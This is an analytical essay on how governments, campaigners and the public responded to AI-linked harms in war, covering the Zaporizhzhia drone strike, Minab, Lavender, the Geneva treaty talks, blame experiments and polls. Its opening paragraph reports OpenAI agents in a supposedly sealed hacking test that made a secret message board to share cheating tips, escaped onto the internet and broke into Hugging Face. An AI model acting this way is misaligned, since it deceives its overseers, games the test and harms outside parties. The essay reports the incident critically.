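The OpenAI incident, in which nobody died, is a closer comparison because it happened in the same month as the Zaporizhzhia strike, July 2026. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) describes both. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Agents set up a secret message board and shared tips on cheating. They later got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find help with the test.

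The public did not learn that AI had apparently guided the drone in Zaporizhzhia until 24 August, 49 days after the strike. Ruberry wrote that day that analysts said the incident crossed a dangerous threshold. By then, OpenAI researchers had been talking publicly about the message board for almost three weeks.

The break-in became part of the general discussion of AI. Reuters cited it to explain why Americans were worried, and the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. An American state can sue an American company, but there was much less anyone could do to Russia over three more deaths beyond what they were already doing over the war.

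This is only one pair of events, and they differ in many ways besides the deaths. OpenAI admitted what had happened, whereas the evidence about the drone came from Ukrainian experts, whose country was at war with the drone's owner. A big public argument about slowing AI development also followed the break-in. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news about AI companies' calls for a slowdown. We don't know how many of them would have cared about the break-in by itself. We also can't tell whether the break-in explains why 73% saw a high risk of hacking in October, because people worried about hackers long before July.

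Gordon treats the drone as a more lethal version of the same problem. After describing the escaped agents, Gordon asks readers to imagine them carrying weapons, then adds that "no imagination is required" because this is already happening in Ukraine. I think these are different dangers. OpenAI's agents did something their developers had tried to prevent, whereas the drone, if Ukraine's reconstruction is right, flew badly but was attacking the place its operators had chosen. Although only the strike killed anyone, someone who fears AI escaping human control has good reason to find the break-in more worrying.

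### The UN and the Red Cross

On 25 August, the day after the New York Times story, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross jointly called on governments to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously. The timing could make the appeal look like a response to Zaporizhzhia.

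The appeal was probably not a response to the strike. It names no incident, and two large organisations are unlikely to have drafted, agreed and scheduled it overnight. It renewed a joint call from October 2023, reported in UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. That call already described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line and set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. In June 2026, before the strike, ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* made the same demand and named the same November conference as the place to start.

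JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) attributes the appeal to the growing use of autonomous and AI-guided weapons. That explanation is more plausible than any single cause. Wars fought with many drones made the subject more pressing, and the approaching conference determined the date of the appeal.

Guterres and Spoljaric also do not seem to have accepted that machines had already selected and killed soldiers, as reports from Bakhmut claimed. If those reports were true, "dangerously close" was out of date. Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, wrote that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls* referred to "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones. Experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) likewise said there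 was no confirmed use against people.

At the same briefing, Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross said that weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention already exist. His statement is consistent with the doubts, since a Phalanx gun or a Harpy fits that description without ever having targeted a person. Mélanie Régimbal, a UN disarmament official, said Guterres had urged governments not to wait for an atrocity before acting.

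On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, expressed "horror" at reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, and joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. A Reuters story carried by Citizen Digital put the deaths in August, presumably because that was when they became news. Its headline was about Türk's warning that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and it mentioned the drones after a passage on deaths in American detention.

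OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), another entry with an AI-written summary, says that the incident prompted urgent calls for a ban. The incident gave Türk a strong new example, but he had already been calling for rules. According to Ford's *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones* (2026), he said in a speech on 15 June that drones had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan that year, and he called for urgent regulation. According to BSS's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* (2026), he told the UN Human Rights Council that the UN had long warned against lethal autonomous weapons and that "this reality is now upon us".

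That speech came five days after *New Scientist* reported the Ukrainian test, and the report may have influenced him. But he was talking about drones in general, and most of the drones that kill civilians have a pilot. His position in June was already close to what he said in September. In November, the week before the conference, he again called for a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons.

### The conference in Geneva

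Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In November 2026, they met in Geneva for the treaty's seventh Review Conference, and most wanted to begin negotiating binding rules.

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By midweek, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 slightly more cautiously, as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. If all 98 belong to the CCW, about three quarters of its 128 members are at least open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

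Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the following days:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the important words in square brackets, which means that they were in dispute. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
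3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which would mostly spell out existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
4. During Friday night, the protocol became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts.
5. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding.
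6. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The result gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. Members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to a group that works on the law of war, thinks that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere.

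Russia and the United States objected for somewhat different reasons. The US delegation preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and raised procedural objections. In the final hours, Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate", and delegates heard that its team had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

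### Did the incidents affect the talks?

The push for a treaty was well under way before Minab and Zaporizhzhia. In 2025, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, noted that the expert group's three-year mandate would end in 2026, so the members had to decide what came next. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states had declared in September that they were ready to negotiate, and 156 states backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons the same year. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a negotiating mandate at the November conference. Without the two incidents, the same governments would still have met in November to debate much the same text.

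In September 2025, 42 states jointly declared that they were ready to negotiate from a particular draft. The 98 states counted as supportive in November 2026 include some that were merely open to negotiating, so support did not necessarily more than double. A government could well have been open to negotiating all along without having signed the earlier statement. The incidents may have won over a few governments, but these counts cannot show it.

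Campaigners did use the incidents. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an August briefing that urged governments to start negotiating, linked to reports on AI-guided drones in Ukraine, American use of AI in the war with Iran, and Lavender. This is a sensible way to show that the problem is real, but two of the three examples are mainly about targeting support systems such as Lavender and Maven, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover.

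Even the Zaporizhzhia incident would not clearly violate the proposed treaty. According to JURIST, the UN and the Red Cross want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot predict. The Russian drone's software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, so its makers could say that it targeted objects rather than people. It would be debatable whether the drone was too unpredictable to be legal. The drones that reportedly killed soldiers in the Ukrainian test would be a much clearer violation, but Ukraine has never confirmed that test.

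The incidents also did not change the positions of the governments that mattered most. The two countries that led the opposition to binding rules in November were responsible for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and Minab. Neither had been expected to lead the campaign for a treaty, and a country that has just used a weapon has an extra reason not to call it unacceptable. Under a consensus rule, one government can block a treaty even if an incident alarms 98 others.

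### Changes in the US military

Central Command's response to Minab is easier to connect to the incident. After the strike, the command decided to tighten its targeting procedures and use more AI to check targets. Palantir's new feature also deals with outdated records like the one for the school. Neither change would probably have come when it did without the deaths at the school.

More AI may well be the right remedy, since a program could check every record in the target database against recent satellite images without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people.

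But some staff had reportedly trusted Maven to catch problems like this one, and people will have more reason to trust a tool that does catch many of them. Suppose it flags 95 out of 100 mislabelled sites. Officers who see it catch one error after another may stop examining the sites it does not flag, and the five it missed could include a clinic in an unmarked building. Stricter procedures would help if they required someone to examine the unflagged sites anyway. Rehiring the civilian-harm specialists would be another way to get those sites examined.

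Minab therefore worked as a warning about bad data and hurried checks. It led the military to change how it uses AI, but not to use it less. Barnett and Scher's complaint about "shallow, local patches" applies fairly well here, although a patch that prevents missile strikes on schools would still be valuable.

The larger change in US policy on autonomous weapons began with a June memorandum that ordered a rapid update of the Pentagon's directive. The memorandum came after Minab, but its stated purpose was to keep pace with AI rather than to respond to Minab. If Senator Gallego's worries about the update are right, the United States could end 2026 with stricter checks on old target records but looser rules for autonomous weapons.

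## Why is it hard to show that the machine was responsible?

People outside the armed forces can rarely check what the software did. A drone that picks its own target looks just like one with a pilot, and armed forces keep secret the records that would show which it was. AI's part in a strike has typically become public months or years later, and by then officials have often blamed a person, sometimes with good reason. Most rules and reporting schemes for AI accidents also do not cover war. These obstacles probably weakened the reaction to AI's role in Gaza and Minab. They explain less about the reaction to Zaporizhzhia, where the evidence was fairly good and came out within seven weeks.

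### What would prove that a drone chose its own target?

Arthur Holland Michel described the problem in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) in 2021, soon after the UN panel's report on Libya. He argued that someone watching the Kargu-2s attack would have struggled to tell whether an operator was connected to them. The maker's brochure is also weak evidence, because companies exaggerate their AI to sell drones. He thought such sales claims were about as credible as a rogue user's assurance that a person is always in the loop. Even taking the weapon apart will not always reveal what it can do.

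A weapon's wreckage may not show whether a person or software chose the target. Suppose a drone has a camera, a radio and software that recognises trucks. The operator can choose a truck on the screen or switch on a mode in which the software chooses one. The wreckage looks the same either way. A flight log could settle the question if it recorded whether the command to lock on came from the operator or the software.

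| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses or video | A drone attacked | Whether anybody was steering it |
| No radio signals | No pilot was steering it by radio | Whether it used a cable, flew to fixed coordinates or chose a target |
| A camera and computer in the wreckage | It could have run recognition software | Whether it did |
| Readable code with a list of target types | It could choose such targets | Whether it chose the one it hit |
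| A flight log | Whether a person or the software chose the target | Whether the log is genuine |
| A statement from the user or maker | What the drone was meant to do | Whether it did that |

Nobody has published a flight log for the incidents in Libya and Zaporizhzhia or the test near Bakhmut. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code, partly through luck. Some of the Russian drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, Meduza reports, and the Russians had not encrypted the computer. If they encrypted it in future drones, investigators would find a camera, a computer and no antenna, which would make autonomy likely but would not show what the software was programmed to detect.

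In that case, the drone's behaviour might help show whether a pilot chose the target. If a drone never sends video, trails no cable and still follows a moving van around a corner, no pilot can have picked the van from the drone's own camera. The attack in Zaporizhzhia could not provide this kind of evidence because its target, a petrol station, does not move.

For the Ukrainian test, the main evidence is an admission by the drone's maker. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) also reports a Ukrainian commander's statement that his drone pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions. The two accounts could both be true, because the commander was describing his unit's normal practice and the maker was describing a single test. Since the commander did not address that particular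 attack, his statement is weak evidence against the maker's account.

Even with a complete log, people could disagree about whether the weapon counted as autonomous. Holland Michel thought that the Kargu-2s would count under most definitions if they could tell many kinds of target apart, but that they were closer to heat-seeking missiles if they only locked on to something and tracked it. He guessed that they were somewhere in between and advised diplomats not to waste time deciding which. That is sensible advice for people drafting rules, who can write them to cover both, but it helps less with public opinion, because a story about a possible killing by a drone that is hard to classify is unlikely to attract much attention.

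Targeting support systems leave no wreckage of their own. A Tomahawk fragment is the same whether Maven or an analyst working without AI proposed the target. Investigators would need computer records showing what the software recommended, what the officer opened and how many seconds passed before the officer approved the target. Even the US military may not have these records in usable form, since its spokesperson said it had no way of knowing whether particular strikes had used AI.

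Having people in the loop makes AI's contribution harder to isolate, but it also provides witnesses who can talk to journalists. The officers who used Lavender could describe how long they looked at each name, whereas nobody watched the ten drones near Bakhmut choose their targets.

### How long disclosure took

The delays below run from each event to the first substantial public account of AI's part in it.

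| Event | AI's part became public | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, late March 2020 | 8 March 2021 | Just under a year | UN experts |
| Gaza, Lavender's lists approved in about late October 2023 | 3 April 2024 | More than five months | Israeli intelligence officers |
| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | 10 June 2026 | About two years | The drone's maker |
| Minab, 28 February 2026 | September 2026 | Six to seven months | Officials speaking to Bloomberg |
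| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | 24 August 2026 | 49 days | Ukrainian experts and officials |

Some of these dates are debatable. The press did not notice the Libya report until late May 2021, which would make that delay 14 months. The Israeli military was advertising Gospel in November 2023, so only Lavender stayed hidden for long. Reporters were asking about AI at Minab in March, but the account of how staff relied on Maven came in September. The date of the *New Scientist* story about the Ukrainian test comes from the Oxford Internet Institute, and the two-year figure comes from the drone maker's recollection.

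The delay was shortest in the case where the victims' side, Ukraine, held the Russian wreckage as evidence and had good reason to publicise it. It was longest for Ukraine's own test, which broke the country's official policy and which only people on its side could have revealed. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if people publish what helps them. The table includes only events that became public. If an army has kept an autonomous killing secret since 2022, that delay is already longer than any in the table.

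A late disclosure has to compete with the explanation people heard first. In March, officials played down AI's role at Minab. When Bloomberg reported otherwise half a year later, it added a detail to a story most people thought they already knew.

Faster disclosure might not have changed much, though. The Zaporizhzhia incident had the shortest delay in the table, but no poll shows that it alarmed the public.

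### The nearest human

Early explanations of accidents with complicated machines tend to blame the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this tendency after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the safety driver of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges.

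The most detailed example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After a shutdown, a relief valve jammed open and the reactor's cooling water drained away. No gauge in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

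Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The early coverage drew on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the nuclear regulator. Later inquiries criticised the control room's design and found that managers had ignored filters that kept clogging, but people continued to blame the operators. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that people treated those mistakes as the whole explanation when the instruments had misled the operators.

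Officials also blamed human error for Minab at first, but they did not name anyone, so the public had no equivalent of the Uber driver to blame.

Lavender fits the idea better. An army could set a pace that makes its own rules on checking targets impossible to follow and then, after a wrong strike, point out that the officer had broken them. *Meaningful human command* (2023) calls soldiers in this position "cooked apples", as opposed to bad apples, meaning sane people who are not responsible for their decisions because their small role in the system has deprived them of awareness and control. There is no public sign that the Israeli army has punished anyone in this way over Lavender.

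### When blaming people is right

Blaming humans is mostly right in the known military cases, although Elish's argument can make it sound as though such blame is usually a mistake. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) proposes that people are blameworthy only if they understood the situation, could intervene and decided freely. It calls an action reckless if someone can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it.

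The officer known as B. partly meets this test. He knew he was checking only whether each target was male, and he could presumably have looked longer at some names, although his superiors wanted more targets. The case against those who approved Lavender's lists is much stronger. The army knew from a check that about one name in ten was wrong, and it went ahead. The people who approved the lists were far from the human nearest the machine, so blaming them is compatible with what Elish says.

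Some philosophers think that weapons with greater autonomy would leave nobody to blame for what they do. Robert Sparrow imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He concluded that nobody could justly be held responsible, because neither the programmer nor the commander fully controlled the aircraft's decision and punishing a machine makes no sense. Critics of this "responsibility gap" argument reply that a commander who sends out such an aircraft supervises it and must answer for what it does.

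For today's weapons, the critics have the better argument. Lavender ranked people by the signs its makers had trained it to detect. The drone in Zaporizhzhia flew to the petrol station its operators had chosen. The users of both systems knew what they were using the machine to do, though they may not have known exactly who would die.

Governments can also be liable when no individual is identified. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) draws a parallel with landmines. After the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission considered whether each state was liable for civilians killed or injured by anti-personnel mines. Such a claim does not require identifying the soldier who laid a particular mine.

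The companies that make the parts are harder to hold accountable. Nvidia says it cannot track each of its small computers after a sale, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Commanders can be entirely to blame for how they used Lavender even if many of the victims would have lived without it. Public debate often treats blame and causation as the same question, as in the Semafor headline that humans, "not AI", were to blame for Minab. Someone who accepts that headline may conclude that the strike holds no lesson about AI, even if the software made the human mistake more likely.

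### What experiments show about blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's thought experiment into a survey of 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Half were told the pilot was an experienced human, and the other half that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

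In all three countries, people held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. In the United States and Germany, the general's average score was clearly above the midpoint of the scale only when the pilot was an AI. People blamed the AI less than the human pilot, but still a good deal, and the average for pilot and general together hardly changed. So some of the responsibility shifted from the pilot to the general, although people still blamed a general who sent an AI less than a human pilot who dropped the bomb.

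Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, used a murkier story. An officer orders an operator to send an armed robot on a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. The robot fires its machine gun in circumstances that are "not fully clear", and a civilian girl dies. The 282 participants read about either a simpler or a more sophisticated robot, and their average blame scores, again from 1 to 7, were:

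| | Simpler robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |

The sophisticated robot attracted more blame, but this did not significantly reduce the blame on either human. The robot's score was below the midpoint of 4, whereas the AI pilot in Kneer and Christen's study scored above it in two of three countries. The stories differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that the AI pilot openly decided to commit a war crime, while nobody knew why the robot had fired. Real incidents are usually more like the robot's. Participants in both studies also knew that a machine had fired the gun or dropped the bomb, which people could not be sure of in Libya.

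What a machine is called also slightly affects how much people blame it. In another of Dawtry and Callan's studies, 145 people read about otherwise identical accidents involving either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". They blamed the robot about 0.3 points more on the same scale. An army that calls Lavender "simply a database" may therefore benefit from the word, though the effect is too small to explain much.

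People may be more lenient to a machine when a human has also failed. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked about cars in which a human and a machine share the driving. Machine drivers often received about as much blame as humans in similar roles. But when both drivers made a mistake, the machine received less blame, according to the summary in Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. Minab is closer to the case where both made a mistake, because people had neglected the database and software had failed to catch the error. If the finding carries over from cars to missiles, even a full account of Maven's role would leave most of the blame with the staff.

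Neither military experiment included a question about the manufacturer. Dawtry and Callan note that research on self-driving cars suggests autonomy shifts blame from the driver to the manufacturer. It is unclear whether people would feel the same about Palantir, because the Pentagon can demand tests before it buys, while a car buyer cannot inspect the software.

Trials add another difficulty because software cannot be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civilian cases, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. At first, 36% put some of the fault on the AI system itself. They were then told that the law does not allow this and asked to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. The AI's share often went to the victim or the user, in between 27% and 73% of those cases depending on how one counts.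 A military court could similarly shift blame to an operator, but nobody seems to have tested this.

People also disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. Across the three studies in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants' views on this were the most important factor in whether they blamed an AI system. If someone finds the idea absurd, better evidence about what a drone's software did might change their view of the cause but not whom they blame.

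### Rules and reporting schemes that leave war out

Civilian law increasingly requires companies to report serious AI incidents, but the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not make armed forces disclose incidents involving those systems. Although the Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, it does not cover software that ranks people for an army to bomb. Israel is outside the EU, so the Act would not have governed Lavender anyway. The military exclusion matters more as a precedent for international schemes.

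*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, based on regulation as of April 2026, for deciding which incidents need an international response. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and then whether the incident is in scope. If it passes both tests, they ask how severe the harm was, whether it could spread across borders and whether it is reversible. The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard", where "discard" means that no international response is needed.

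The researchers tried this on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code and the chatbot Grok's production of sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The researchers discarded three incidents, including Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel, which they excluded because it was military.

Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own and leave the scope to existing law, which differs between countries. Even without the exclusion, Lavender might not have qualified for escalation. The deaths would easily have been severe enough, but escalation under the scheme also depends on whether containing the harm requires international coordination. One army was using the system in one territory, so assessors could reasonably disagree about whether it did.

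There is a practical case for leaving war out of civilian reporting schemes. Governments are unlikely to report their targeting methods to a civilian body, and requiring them to could cause a scheme to fail that would be useful for everything else. The laws of war also already apply to these attacks. But the main military effort, the Geneva talks, is about autonomous weapons, so Lavender and Maven fall outside both it and the civilian schemes.

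Civil aviation's approach to investigation would suit these cases. Gomez and colleagues note that international rules require investigators to examine even near misses, and to do so without assigning blame. This lets investigators ask what a cockpit display contributed to a crash without first deciding whether the pilot deserves punishment. A military version would need the armed forces' records, but the people who hold them often have the most to lose from releasing them.

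Some public databases do include military cases. The AI Incident Database, which accepts alleged harms, lists Lavender and Gospel as incident 672. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the Minab school strike, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*. It classifies the strike as an AI incident in which Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack.

That is much weaker evidence than an official finding that AI was partly responsible. An AI wrote both the summary and the reasons for the classification, and the page carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official view. The reasons rest on what a press article "explicitly mentions". The argument is that AI was used throughout the war and sped up and informed decisions, so it directly contributed to the harm. The reasons don't address whether the missiles would have hit the school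 without Maven.

The details are unreliable too. The entry gives more than 175 civilian deaths, well above the UN mission's later count. It also lists the AI's task as recognition or object detection, though that was probably not what failed at Minab.

The monitor is still useful for finding news reports, but it is poor evidence that AI caused a particular death. A rise in its military entries could as easily reflect more press interest in AI as more harm. It would help to attach confidence levels to causal claims, as researchers have already proposed for the AI Incident Database. An entry on Minab could then record fairly high confidence that Maven recommended the site and much lower confidence that the school would have been spared without Maven.

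## Why do people tolerate AI harms in war?

Most people dislike machines that decide by themselves whom to kill, but many will accept them in some circumstances. In polls and experiments, Americans supported these weapons much more when told that rival countries were building them first, or that the weapons would mistake fewer civilians for fighters than a human pilot would. People object less to AI that suggests targets to an officer, which is roughly what Lavender, Gospel and Maven do.

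This research is better evidence of what people would accept than of how they react to harm. In nearly all of the studies other than the experiments on blame, people judge a weapon before anything has gone wrong.

### What people in nine countries would accept

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They preregistered the survey, recording their predictions before collecting the data so that they could not change them to fit the results.

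Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the AI had progressively more freedom to act. The nine-country figures below are simple averages of the national scores.

| Use of AI | Lethal? | Nine countries | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes | No | 5.27 | 5.22 | 5.08 |
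| Recommend safe evacuation routes during combat | No | 5.15 | 5.15 | 4.94 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 5.10 | 4.99 | 4.71 |
| Identify possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | 5.05 | 4.85 | 4.67 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | Yes | 4.92 | 4.83 | 4.45 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.51 | 4.31 | 3.89 |

Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. It scored about 0.4 points lower on average than AI that only suggests attacks, with the smallest drop in Taiwan (0.22) and the largest in Germany (0.65). The difference was consistent but not big on a seven-point scale. The UK was the only country where the average fell below 4, the middle of the scale.

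The autonomous system was also fairly easy to accept. The question described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", without mentioning civilians or mistakes. Americans gave this system 4.31 but gave 6.05 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The more likely explanation seems to be that many people agree with the principle without applying it to every weapon, though someone could also hold both views by counting the decision to switch the system on as human control.

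Ipsos conducted the survey between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Only the last three days overlapped with the war against Iran, so the answers are close to a baseline from before the Minab strike. In Quinnipiac's poll in late March, a small majority of Americans opposed using AI to select military targets. Comparing the two polls gives only weak evidence that Minab turned people against AI targeting, because they asked about different uses of AI. Ipsos asked about AI that identifies "potential targets", which leaves more for a person to decide than AI that selects them. The polls also used different scales and ways of reaching people.

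Many participants had no opinion, with "cannot assess" answers ranging from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to leave all six questions unanswered, so the averages may slightly overstate how accepting the public is.

### Who supports military AI?

The best predictor of support for military AI was whether people thought AI was good for society. Jungherr and colleagues measured this with four statements that didn't mention weapons, for example that AI will help the economy grow and help governments manage crises. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point on this scale was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six military uses. Someone who scored 6 on AI's benefits would rate military AI about 1.35 points higher than someone who scored 3. That difference is three times the average drop in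 support when the human was removed from a lethal attack.

Hawkishness, or willingness to use military force, came second at 0.17 points. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons had almost no relationship with support for the six uses taken together. But for the fully autonomous weapon, each extra point of opposition went with 0.13 points less support.

These correlations come from a single survey, so they do not establish that enthusiasm for AI makes people accept military AI. If it does, a civilian AI scandal might turn more people against military AI than a drone strike would.

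People who saw AI as riskier were more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support for military AI in general, and 0.15 points more for the fully autonomous weapon. The risks included job losses, loss of control over our lives and threats to humanity's existence.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who think AI is dangerous may also think their country needs it as long as its enemies have it. Or they may simply see AI as powerful, for both good and ill.

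Another possible explanation is that some people agree with almost any statement. In Taiwan, the average participant agreed that the island should do everything in its power, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31), but also that military force is never justified (5.48). Ipsos screened out many people who ticked the same answer throughout, but a milder tendency to agree would remain. This would raise several of the study's correlations, including the one between perceived risk and support.

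If the finding is real, a frightening incident is less likely to restrain armies, because people could become more afraid of AI and also want their own side to have more of it.

### When rivals build the weapons first

Gallup found a similar pattern in the United States. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% of Americans opposed the country developing autonomous AI weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and strong support rose 13 points to 25% under that scenario.

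Brookings, a Washington think tank, had found nearly the same shift in August 2018 with a question about developing AI for warfare. Support rose from 30% to 45% and opposition fell from 39% to 25% when the question mentioned adversaries who were already doing it. In both polls, opponents led by nine points without any mention of rivals, and supporters led by about twenty points with it.

The polls may exaggerate the effect of mentioning a rival, because asking a question and then repeating it with a rival added encourages people to reconsider. But most Americans already believe something close to the added premise. In Gallup's poll, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. Their answer to the second question may therefore better predict what they would accept in practice. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study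 of 2,500 Americans, also examines external threats, and Jungherr and colleagues cite it as evidence that competition with adversaries is associated with more support for these weapons.

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia belonged to Russia, a rival of the United States. An American who read about it might conclude both that autonomous weapons are terrible and that the US Army needs them. The same person might also want a treaty that binds both countries, but neither poll question included that option.

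### What changes people's minds in experiments

Survey experiments give randomly chosen groups different information, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the information. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran an early survey experiment on autonomous weapons. It built on a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, in which about 55% of Americans opposed these weapons.

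In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) describes a study in which participants read different descriptions of autonomous weapons. Some read that the weapons would protect US troops. Some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that public opposition depends on context, and that many people know so little about the subject that they may have no settled opinion.

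In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested reasons to like autonomous weapons but no reasons to fear them, such as robots going haywire or killing civilians. Horowitz replied that bad news would very probably increase opposition, but that Carpenter had already shown people start out opposed. Carpenter also noted that 50% of participants still opposed the weapons after receiving favourable information. Among participants who received no such information, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. If both accounts are right, the information mostly won over undecided people.

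In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka directly tested how the risk of accidents affects support for autonomous weapons. In June 2022, they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander wants to attack a suspected training camp near a village and can send either a remotely piloted drone or one that picks its own target. Participants said which drone the commander should use. Some also read how often each kind of drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations.

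| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | about 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | about 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | about 66% |

The researchers reported the 7% directly. The other shares are rough conversions from their odds ratios, which compare each group with the one before it. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled in the second group and rose tenfold in the third. The last change was small enough to be due to chance.

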